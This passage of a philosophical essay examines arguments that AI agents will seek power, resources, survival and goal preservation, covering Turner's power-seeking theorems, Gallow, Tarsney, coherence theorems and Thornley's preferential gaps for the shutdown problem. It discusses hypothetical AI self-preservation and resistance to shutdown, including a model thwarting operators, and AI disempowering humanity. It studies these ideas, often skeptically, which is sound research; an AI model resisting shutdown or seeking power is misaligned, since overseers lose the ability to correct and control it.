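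A prediction of catastrophic goal pursuit assumes more. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us would find world domination unappealing even if we could have it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may put at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

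To disempower humanity for the sake of its goal, an AI system would therefore have to care remarkably little about doing so, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad doubts that developers are likely to produce such a system from a language model. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could fill in what a badly specified goal leaves out. The answer is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could carry out such a plan, since a model's answers may help us predict only its other answers.

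### What it takes to pursue a useful means

Suppose that a library has put an AI system in charge of digitizing its books, and that more computing time would help with the work. We can predict that the system will try to get more if four conditions hold:

- The goal lasts as long as the plan. If the system stops caring about the books before the extra computing time arrives, the goal gives it no reason to keep asking.
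- The system truly believes that the means serves the goal. Computing time may be very useful, but a system that doesn't know this, or doesn't know that it can ask, won't ask for that reason.
- The system acts on the belief. Stich's factory employee Otto remembered the instruction and saw the red light, yet did nothing.
- No competing aim is stronger. The system may also want to stay within its budget, finish by Friday or avoid annoying the librarian.

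The prediction doesn't require the system to maximize anything exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a system as an agent even if it maximizes utility only approximately. But Cherniak's minimal rationality isn't enough, because the system must be rational about computing time while it works on the books. The same system could be very bad at choosing between charities without affecting the prediction.

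*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that people who argue from instrumental convergence tend to picture one overriding goal that determines all the rest, while living things have several goals and must settle for trade-offs, compromises or partly random choices. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent will pursue any one instrumental goal without limit. But it is a weaker reason to doubt that the agent will pursue that goal at all, since an animal that has to balance hunger, fear and tiredness still spends much of its day looking for food.

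### Resources, survival and goals

For resource acquisition, the strict requirement is that the system has no stronger competing aim. Acquiring resources nearly always takes time, effort or goodwill, or carries some risk. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery, so a rational agent wouldn't do it. The requirement on the system's goal is weaker. The goal only has to last until the system has the resource, and it can change before then if the new goal favors the same resource. The system also has to believe that the resource is useful, but this isn't very demanding, since human writing contains plenty of evidence that money and computing power are useful.

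Self-preservation requires a goal that extends past the moment of shutdown. A system that wants only to answer the current question loses nothing if somebody switches it off afterward. To resist shutdown, a system must also know that somebody is about to switch it off, that it could stop them, and that the work would suffer without it, which may be false if an identical copy would take over. It may need to act on these beliefs only once, though, so it doesn't have to be reliable for very long. A strong enough desire to do what its operators want would still outweigh the reason to resist.

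Predicting goal preservation requires even stronger assumptions. The system needs a goal that concerns the time after the goal might change, it has to know what would change the goal, and it has to judge that later time by its current goal. Even then, keeping the goal may not be the best way to achieve it. Gallow describes an agent who can't pursue her current goal without changing it. She wants only to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible, but pushing it makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one makes her want only to push the left one again.

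Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and argue that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to keep its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. A critic replied in an online discussion of the paper that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

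Another participant in the discussion wrote down two kinds of agent that make the disagreement clearer. Let $V_t$ stand for what an agent values at time $t$ and $s_t$ for the state of the world at that time. One agent maximizes the expected value of

$\sum_t V_0(s_t)$

and so judges every future moment by what it values now. The other maximizes the expected value of

$\sum_t V_t(s_t)$

and so judges each moment by what it will value then. The agent that uses $V_0$ has a reason to protect its present values. The agent that uses $V_t$ would rather replace them with values that are very easy to satisfy.

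The critic seems right about Marian if her goal is a blue wall, because that goal covers the second day even if she no longer has it by then. But Southan and colleagues are right that having a goal today doesn't settle how an agent will judge tomorrow. Southan accepts that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons, for instance because developers build them to judge the future as most people do. Anyone who predicts goal preservation has to show that the system has such a reason, because instrumental rationality alone doesn't provide one.

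### Illustration 1: three goals and one resource

Suppose that one model serves three customers in separate conversations. For the library it tries to digitize books, for a drug company it tries to find promising compounds, and for a chess club it tries to find strong opening moves. More computing time would help with each, and in each conversation the model knows this and can ask for more. Say that it asks with probability 0.9 when it works for the library, 0.8 for the drug company and 0.7 for the chess club. An observer who thinks that the next customer is equally likely to be any of the three should expect a request with probability

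$\frac{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7}{3} = 0.8$

The model has no goal that lasts from one conversation to the next, but the observer can still predict fairly well that it will seek computing time.

He has no similar reason to predict that the model will protect the goal of digitizing books. Once the chess club's conversation begins, the model no longer has that goal, and nothing it wants for the chess club gives it a reason to bring the goal back. While working for the library, the model might still try to protect the goal if it cared what happened to the books after the conversation and saw a way to influence that. But then it would have a reason to protect a different goal in each of the three conversations, whereas it has a reason to seek more computing time in all of them.

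Self-preservation falls in between. Each goal is a reason to keep the model running until that goal is achieved, but the goal of digitizing books is not a reason to keep it running for the chess club.

The prediction about resources has limits too. If the computing time expires at the end of each conversation, the model will keep requesting modest amounts without building up a store. If the time goes into a common account, the total will grow even though the model never planned to accumulate it. A fourth customer, who wants the job done as cheaply as possible, might give the model a reason not to request any extra time.

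### Illustration 2: a plan of twenty steps

Asking for computing time takes one step, while acquiring it secretly might take many. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps, that the system stays on course at each step with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that a single departure ruins the plan. The chance of success is

$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$

If the system stays on course with probability 0.99 instead, it is

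$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$

A difference of four percentage points in reliability at each step more than doubles the chance of finishing the plan. The plan's length matters as much as the reliability of each step. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, a five-step plan succeeds 77 percent of the time, so a system that can't carry out a long plan may still manage a short one.

These figures assume that the system never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes before going on, each step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05r$. If it repairs four out of five, this probability is 0.99, and the plan again succeeds 82 percent of the time, the same as for a system that makes a fifth as many mistakes and repairs none.

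A system can correct a mistake only if it still has the goal that makes it a mistake. A model that picks the wrong file while digitizing books can notice and go back, but if it starts to pursue something else halfway through, it has no reason to return to the books unless a written plan or a user reminds it of the original goal. So recovery helps much more with slips than with changes of goal, and it may not help at all with a step that allows only one attempt. For example, if a system makes a clumsy effort to stop its operators from switching it off, they may not let it try again.

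Mistakes may not be independent either. If 5 percent of runs go wrong at every step and the other 95 percent never go wrong, the whole plan succeeds 95 percent of the time, the same rate as each step. A plan that usually fails may also succeed if many copies try it. Ten independent attempts, each with a 36 percent chance of success, have about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one success, provided that nobody intervenes after the early failures.

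### Turner and the counting of goals

Several researchers have tried to prove that having power or keeping options open serves most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best known of these proofs in 2021, and Thorstad presents it in a slightly simplified form. In the proof, an agent moves among finitely many states, each of which gives it a reward, and a factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows a course with the highest total reward, counted this way. The observer doesn't know which states carry which rewards, so Turner and colleagues consider every way of swapping the rewards among the states and ask what holds for most of them.

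A simplified example shows how most ways of assigning rewards can lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown. An agent that cares mostly about long-run reward can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of these, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other four, because the room has more states.

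In the general result, the power of a state $s$ is

$\mathrm{Power}_c(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E_{R \sim c}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $c$ gives the probability of each reward function, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most an agent can earn starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an optimal agent can expect to do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have.

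Suppose that state A offers a copy of every course that state B offers, with some states relabeled. Turner and colleagues prove that A then has at least as much power as B for most ways of swapping the rewards. They also prove that moving toward the larger set of courses is optimal at least as often as moving toward the smaller one, provided that the agent can't reach either set by any other move. Since shutdown offers only one course, optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

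Thorstad objects that an agent can value open options without taking everything for itself. He also imagines engineers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If agents would go, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally, then the number of states was also a poor guide to how the agent would respond to shutdown.

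Thorstad's other objection is to the assumption that the observer doesn't know the agent's rewards. An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on those it might have had. Thorstad, for example, prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. He would rob her if the two values were reversed, but that doesn't make her any less safe. The count of reward functions matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with a different one, which depends on training, and the theorem doesn't model training.

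Optimality also matters. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. They computed optimal policies for half of them, gave the other half random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy kept the agent in the same state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and reached more states. This fits Turner's result and suggests that the tendency comes from pursuing rewards well, not just from the structure of the environment. The finding may not extend to language models, which are far more complex than policies for ten-state environments.

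### Gallow and Tarsney on unknown goals

Gallow considers Sia, an ideally rational agent who maximizes expected utility, and an observer who knows nearly nothing about her desires. He treats her desires as randomly sampled, under three conditions. The observer expects Sia to value every possible world equally on average, thinks she is as likely to value a world above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and learns nothing about how she values one world from how she values others.

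In any one-off choice between two acts, it follows that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts she can have a bias, though not one toward survival or resources. If we also assume that her values for the worlds follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected utility of an act $A$ has a standard deviation of

$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$

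where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. For an act that is sure to lead to one world, this is $\sigma$. For an act that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, it is $0.5\sigma$. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best on the list, and also more likely to be the worst, so Sia leans toward acts that leave less to chance. The bias needn't be large. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

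When Sia faces a sequence of choices, Gallow finds two further biases, one toward keeping her desires and one toward acts that leave her more choices later. The bias toward more choices can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance, because an agent with more choices ahead is harder to predict. Gallow has said he doesn't know which would be stronger in a particular decision. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, and notes that an agent as disruptive as Sia might leave less to chance by dying than by surviving.

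Gallow's third condition on the agent's desires is hard to accept. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips probably also values a world with a million and one. If an agent values similar worlds similarly, learning how much it values one tells us a lot about how much it values others, and a means that works for many similar ends could be more useful than Gallow's results suggest.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. His agent also maximizes expected utility, and the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will go on maximizing. The observer doesn't know what those utilities are, so an assignment of utilities to outcomes stays equally probable when the utilities are swapped among the outcomes, and no range of utilities is ruled out. The agent almost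 certainly prefers some outcomes to others, though. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

If one option keeps open every lottery that another does, and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent almost surely chooses it. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can do nothing, with much the same result as if it had been destroyed, or do something else. General resources such as money, energy and computing power may count too, though Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealization.

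Tarsney finds support for survival as an instrumental goal and Gallow doesn't, mainly because Gallow lets Sia care about the difference between dying and staying alive but idle, while Tarsney treats these as leading to the same outcomes. Tarsney's assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist in the end, but Gallow's is safer if the agent also cares about what it does along the way.

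Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict, in each case, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof covers any number of outcomes above two, but an example with four shows why. Suppose one option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely, while a second lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one will take the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome will take the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict which option such agents will favor without knowing whether they would be happy with most outcomes or only a few.

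This matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty could achieve almost any goal very well. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more informative about an AI with a real chance of gaining such power than about one among many competitors, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things it wants.

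Tarsney considers agents that are moved partly by non-instrumental considerations, such as an aversion to seeking power. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion, there is no situation in which we can be certain it will choose power. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's basic preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney suggests that such agents might still be more likely, on balance, to choose power. This seems right for that observer, but it doesn't apply where developers have trained a system to dislike seeking power and have some evidence that the training worked.

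The proofs of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all concern agents that never choose worse by their own lights. Random mistakes would weaken the predictions without reversing them. Suppose that an ideal agent would take the more powerful of two options with probability 0.75, and that the actual agent picks the option it values less 20 percent of the time, whichever that is. It then takes the more powerful option with probability

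$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$

The result stays above one half as long as the agent errs less than half the time. But if the error is systematic, as when a model always takes the first option, its choice depends on how someone ordered the list.

Tarsney's assumption that the agent is certain of its future goals matters more for language models. A model that expects to have different goals tomorrow may have little reason to gather power for tomorrow, since a version of itself with opposing goals might use that power. In the first illustration, the model had a reason to ask for computing time under all three goals because it could use the time at once. If the time were not available until the next conversation, the model would have a reason to ask for it on the library's behalf only if it expected to be working for the library then.

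### Whether rationality carries over to new conditions

These results concern what a rational agent would do, so we still need a reason to think that a particular system will act as one in a situation it hasn't faced before. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the intentional stance can't supply this reason. People who worry about AI risk expect a system to behave in some new way once it is deployed, and they explain this by saying that it is goal-directed. If "goal-directed" just means that the stance reliably predicts the system's behavior, we have checked this only in circumstances we have observed. None of those involved human extinction, and the stance's success in them doesn't show that it would work in circumstances that do. Shah thinks the stance explains our ordinary concept of an agent well enough, but that arguments about risk need something else, such as knowledge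 of a system's mechanisms, trends in its behavior, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

The best reply is that we can require a description of a system's beliefs and desires to predict its behavior in new conditions as well as familiar ones. To find such a description, we would have to know something about how the system works and how training shaped it, and assume that these facts still hold in the new conditions. On this view, the mechanisms explain why the stance will keep working, but we still define an agent in terms of the stance.

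The reply is sound, but accepting it means accepting most of Shah's point. A chess program meets new positions in almost every game, and we confidently predict that it will find good moves in them because it searches for good moves in any legal position. This supports using the intentional stance for new positions, but we have no reason from this to expect the program to do anything when someone tries to unplug it, because its search covers only chess moves. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged only if its planning covered its own power supply as well as the board. To predict that a language model will resist shutdown, we would similarly need evidence that it connects its own operation with its goals and acts on that connection, preferably in several unfamiliar settings.

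Omohundro's argument from coherence would give a more general reason to expect any system to be rational in every setting. Some writers expect training, as well as self-improvement, to remove any preferences that expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximization throughout but is skeptical of this argument for it.

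## What coherence arguments show

If every advanced system had to act as though it maximized expected utility, nobody would need to study a system's mechanisms to find out whether it will stay rational in a new setting. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument for this from three premises:

- Advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. Nobody will be able to offer them a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss.
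- A system can avoid exploitation only if it acts as though it maximizes expected utility.
- Knowing that a system acts in this way helps us predict what it will do.

Omohundro proposed an early version of the argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed it in essays from 2015 and 2019. Bales bases the first premise more on how people develop AI than on machines improving themselves. Engineers work hard to make systems competent, companies drop the less competent ones, and a system is incompetent to the extent that it gives away resources for nothing.

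Like the intentional stance, the argument concerns only what a system does. It does not require the system to contain a utility function or to calculate anything.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and ten pence. After swapping the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, it has an apple again but only seven pence. Seven more swaps would take the rest of its money.

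The agent prefers to make each swap, but by the same preferences it would have done better to keep its apple and its ten pence. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy would leave it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this particular pump. If it knows that it will eventually swap the carrot for an apple, it can see that giving up the banana means ending up with an apple, and refuse. Philosophers have designed more elaborate series of trades that exploit agents with foresight too. The agent could still decide in advance to stop at the carrot and stick to that plan. But then, as Johan Gustafsson points out in a 2022 book on money pumps, an agent with cyclic preferences must at some point turn down something it strictly prefers, in this case an apple that it would be willing to pay a penny for.

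There is a good argument that cyclic preferences lead to losses when somebody offers the right trades. But the conclusion about expected utility requires ruling out every other way of failing to maximize it.

### What the theorems say

People who use the coherence argument often appeal to "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) takes these to be theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. He examined the theorems they cite and found none that states this.

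The best known is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, and says that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. The others are:

- Continuity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, provided that the chance of A is high enough. If the chance of A is low enough, it prefers B.
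- Independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is the same in both cases. In symbols, if $X \succ Y$, then for any Z and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$

The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. Showing that an agent will lose money by violating an axiom requires a separate argument about that axiom, with its own assumptions.

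The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It applies to an agent that chooses actions based on what it observes, without knowing which of several possible circumstances it is in. The agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes. The Dutch book arguments, which are also cited, show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They place no requirements on the person's preferences.

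Thornley thinks Omohundro's own derivation of expected utility fails because it leaves out completeness. Without that axiom, an agent can have preferences with no cycles and still be unable to rank all its options, because it can't compare some of them.

Thornley's critics found his title unfair. One of them offered a small theorem of the kind he said did not exist. Suppose that for any two states of the world there is an amount that an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no closed loop of moves costs it money overall, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than establishing expected utility. It also assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every move. Another critic said the same reasoning would imply that there are no impossibility theorems about voting,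 because those have assumptions too.

The dispute about the word "theorem" isn't very important, and the critic with the small theorem agreed that no such theorem exists under Thornley's definition. Both also agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The open question is whether an advanced system must have complete preferences.

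### When neither option is better

Completeness can look like an empty requirement. An agent that has to choose between two options will choose one, so it seems the agent must either prefer one or be indifferent.

Thornley answers that a slight improvement to either option ends indifference but need not end other failures to prefer. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But if he has no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave him just as undecided. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield call such gaps "ubiquitous in ordinary life" and want to revise decision theory so that it can advise people who have them.

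A model like one Thornley uses shows how a gap can arise. Suppose the man cares about sentiment and money but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Money may count for anything from 0.4 to 0.6 of the total, and sentiment for the rest. He prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at both ends of this range.

| Option | Sentiment | Money | Score if money counts 0.6 | Score if money counts 0.4 |
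|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+: the egg and a dollar | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A: the egg | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B: the album | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

He prefers A+ to A, but can't compare B with either.

Now somebody offers him two swaps. He starts with A+ and may swap it for B. If he does, he may then swap B for A. Neither swap goes against his preferences, but if he makes both, he has lost a dollar for nothing. If he tosses a coin whenever he has no preference, this will happen one time in four.

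Unlike the agent with the fruit, he could have refused either swap without acting against his preferences. Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Once the man has given up the egg and the dollar, he may keep the album but may not take the egg alone.

Thornley argues that such a policy can't force him to act against his preferences if his strict preferences are transitive and he knows which swaps are coming. Suppose that giving up A+ would leave him only a choice between A, which the policy forbids, and C, which he likes less than A. By transitivity, he also likes C less than A+. Both options are therefore worse to him than A+, and he would have foreseen this and kept A+.

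Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a general choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves results about it. At each point the agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that is strictly worse than another, along with any that it ranks as equal to a discarded plan. If several remain, it picks any of them that wasn't strictly worse than some other acceptable plan at an earlier point. In the example, the man starts with three plans, which end with A+, B and A. He discards the plan that ends with A because it is worse than the one that ends with A+, and he picks either of the others. If he picks B, he still doesn't take A later, when only B and A are available.

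Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if it also never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences are opportunistic if they follow the rule and reason backward from the end of the series, even when chance decides some of the steps. The proofs don't require full transitivity either, only that no cycle includes a strict preference.

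So an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losing money if it keeps track of what it could have had. A language model that starts each conversation afresh can't apply the rule to swaps across conversations unless something records them.

### Whether an agent would complete its preferences

Thornley is interested in preferential gaps because of the shutdown problem. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either being shut down early or running longer, which gives it some reason to cause the shutdown or prevent it. If the agent has a preferential gap between the two, a small advantage on either side doesn't create a preference, and the agent won't use resources to make either outcome more likely. Such an agent could be hard to exploit and still have no interest in self-preservation.

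Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences would not stay that way. Four years earlier, Wentworth had held that incomplete preferences do no harm. He came to believe that such an agent can do better by its own standards if it commits itself to more complete preferences.

Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and will get several chances to exchange it for another. They exchange it only if both prefer the new topping. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite of the three and John's least favorite. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. When they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the exchange, so they may miss a later chance to exchange anchovy for pepperoni.

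Before the offers begin, John and David sign a contract. With some probability John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizzas are worth 1, 2 and 3 to David and 2, 3 and 1 to John. Suppose that over many evenings, 20 that would have ended with mushroom end with anchovy instead, and 20 that would have ended with anchovy end with pepperoni. David gains 40 from the first change and loses 20 from the second, while John loses 20 and gains 40. Both are better off by 20, because the net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with 20 pepperoni ones. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent will keep making such commitments until it acts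 as a utility maximizer.

Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, not the incomplete preferences. If John and David can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can accept it for that reason. Thornley proposed that an agent reject any series of trades if another available series ends in something it prefers, and choose freely among the rest. An agent that does this already gets the pepperoni, so it gains nothing from the contract. If it can't see the later offer, it will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

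Wentworth answered that an agent can think about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain prospect as a lottery. In the egg case, suppose that the man has A and can swap it for B, with an even chance of a later offer to exchange B for A+, which he would accept. Swapping gives him a half chance of A+ and a half chance of B. If money counts 0.6, this lottery scores 5.3 and A scores 6; if it counts 0.4, they score 5.2 and 4. Because the two weightings rank them differently, he has no preference between them and can reasonably keep A. He may regret this if the offer would have come, but on one of his own ways of weighing things, swapping would have meant giving up a certain 6 for a lottery worth 5.3.

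Thornley seems to have the stronger argument about the agent's own reasons. But Wentworth and Lorell show how a designer or a training process that looks far ahead might give complete preferences to an agent that lacks them. They mention this case themselves, along with several assumptions they hadn't yet tested, such as that both friends expect the same offers. Thornley accepts that an agent could acquire complete preferences this way and thinks designers should try to prevent it.

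Relying on preferential gaps still raises two difficulties. First, Thornley admits that an agent has no evident reason to preserve them. If it came to prefer B over A, it would make choices that its old preferences already allowed, so protecting its present goals gives it no reason to resist the change. Second, an agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it preferred that plan. Wentworth asks whether such an agent would stop people from pressing the shutdown button if it happened to pick a plan on which nobody presses it.

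Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it has set off toward the hay, we can predict where it will go, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Petersen also proves that when unforeseen options turn up along the way, some gaps always remain in the preferences the rule fills in. These points answer the claim that the agent's preferences become complete. They don't fully answer the worry about the button, since operators care about what the agent does after it has picked its plan.

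### What is left of the premises

Unlike Thornley, Bales thinks the argument for completeness probably succeeds for the purpose of modeling behavior. His own objection to the claim that only utility maximizers avoid exploitation is that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity.

The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and would still pay a penny to avoid a risk of 1 percent, 0.1 percent or any smaller amount. This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets some reduction in risk for its penny. Bales can imagine an advanced system with such preferences, for example one that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. But he doesn't think these preferences would help anyone swindle it. If a stranger demanded £100 in return for preventing infinite suffering,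 the system would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could prevent that suffering more effectively by spending the £100 another way.

Bales also doubts that advanced systems will be immune to exploitation. A system loses nothing from a weakness that nobody exploits, and to exploit one, somebody has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. People can also exploit a system through fraud, threats or knowing more about the stock market, and these methods work even on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. Teaching the system about finance might therefore be a better use of effort than making all its preferences consistent.

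Company boards show that organizations can function with incoherent preferences. Suppose a board consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, even if each member's preferences are transitive. Many companies let their boards decide this way despite fierce competition, presumably because nobody runs a money pump on them or because voting has other advantages.

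Full coherence would also take a great deal of computation. Bales doesn't consider this decisive, since a system might come close to maximizing expected utility with much less computation, or do so only in situations it often meets.

A more surprising problem arises if an AI system with cyclic preferences helps to build its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack one of these, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then give up resources to exchange C for A, which makes things worse by the first system's preferences. So a system that finds a cycle in its own preferences doesn't automatically have a reason to remove it from the systems it builds.

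Bales thinks the risk of exploitation may still push systems somewhat toward acting like utility maximizers, especially in situations that they meet often and where somebody is likely to exploit them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly finds some pressure toward coherence but no guarantee of it. The argument itself doesn't establish how strong that pressure is, so finding out requires experiments on more and less capable models.

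### Everything maximizes something

Bales objects more harshly to the last premise, that we learn something useful from knowing that a system maximizes expected utility. He calls it "false in the most extreme way possible". Without some limit on what the system may value, we can describe any behavior as maximizing expected utility.

The agent that ends up with an apple and seven pence may have preferred a banana to an apple at the first swap, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. If so, an apple now and an apple later are different outcomes, to which it can assign different utilities. It has no cyclic preferences, and it paid three pence for three things it wanted.

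Any agent can be described as maximizing expected utility. Just as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function assigned 1 to whatever an agent does, a utility function can assign 1 to every complete history in which the agent acts as it actually would, and 0 to all others. Shah made this point about AI in 2018, and philosophers had raised it before him. In this sense, a program that always picks the first item on a list maximizes expected utility, and so does one that gives its money to anyone who asks.

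One reply is that the argument was always about utility functions over particular kinds of things. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) turns this reply into a small proof, which assumes that only the final state of the world has value and that nothing happens by chance. Suppose a robot can go from any room in a building to any other, and only the room it ends up in matters. If its policy of always staying where it is is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the study, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the study. By the same reasoning, the study must be at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the policy can be optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

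The proof does not involve anyone trying to take the robot's money. It also extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. If the robot always comes within some small amount of the best it could do, the values of the rooms can differ by at most that amount.

The reply shows that coherence rules out some behavior once we specify what the agent's utility depends on. It doesn't show that a given system cares only about final states. The robot may care about not moving, or it may be unable to compare the rooms, in which case it gives up nothing it prefers by staying put. To predict behavior with this result, we have to find out which kinds of outcome the system pursues. Bales similarly thinks we must limit the utility functions we ascribe to future systems, perhaps by studying present ones. He then asks whether this knowledge of their goals might be more useful than the expected utility theory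 it was supposed to support.

### Whether two descriptions name one outcome

Inconsistent choices by language models raise the same problem. Suppose that a model has option A and ten pence, and will pay a penny to swap whenever a list puts the other option first. It swaps when B is listed first, then swaps back when A is listed first, and ends up with A and eight pence. If the only outcomes are A, B and amounts of money, this is a sure loss. But if the model values picking the first item on a list, it has paid a penny each time for something it values, and has lost nothing by its own standards.

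A framing effect counts as incoherence only if we take the two descriptions to name the same outcome. Suppose an agent supports a treatment when told that 90 patients in 100 will live, but rejects it when told that 10 will die. The agent has reversed its preference if it is choosing between treatments, but not if it is choosing between the sentences that describe them.

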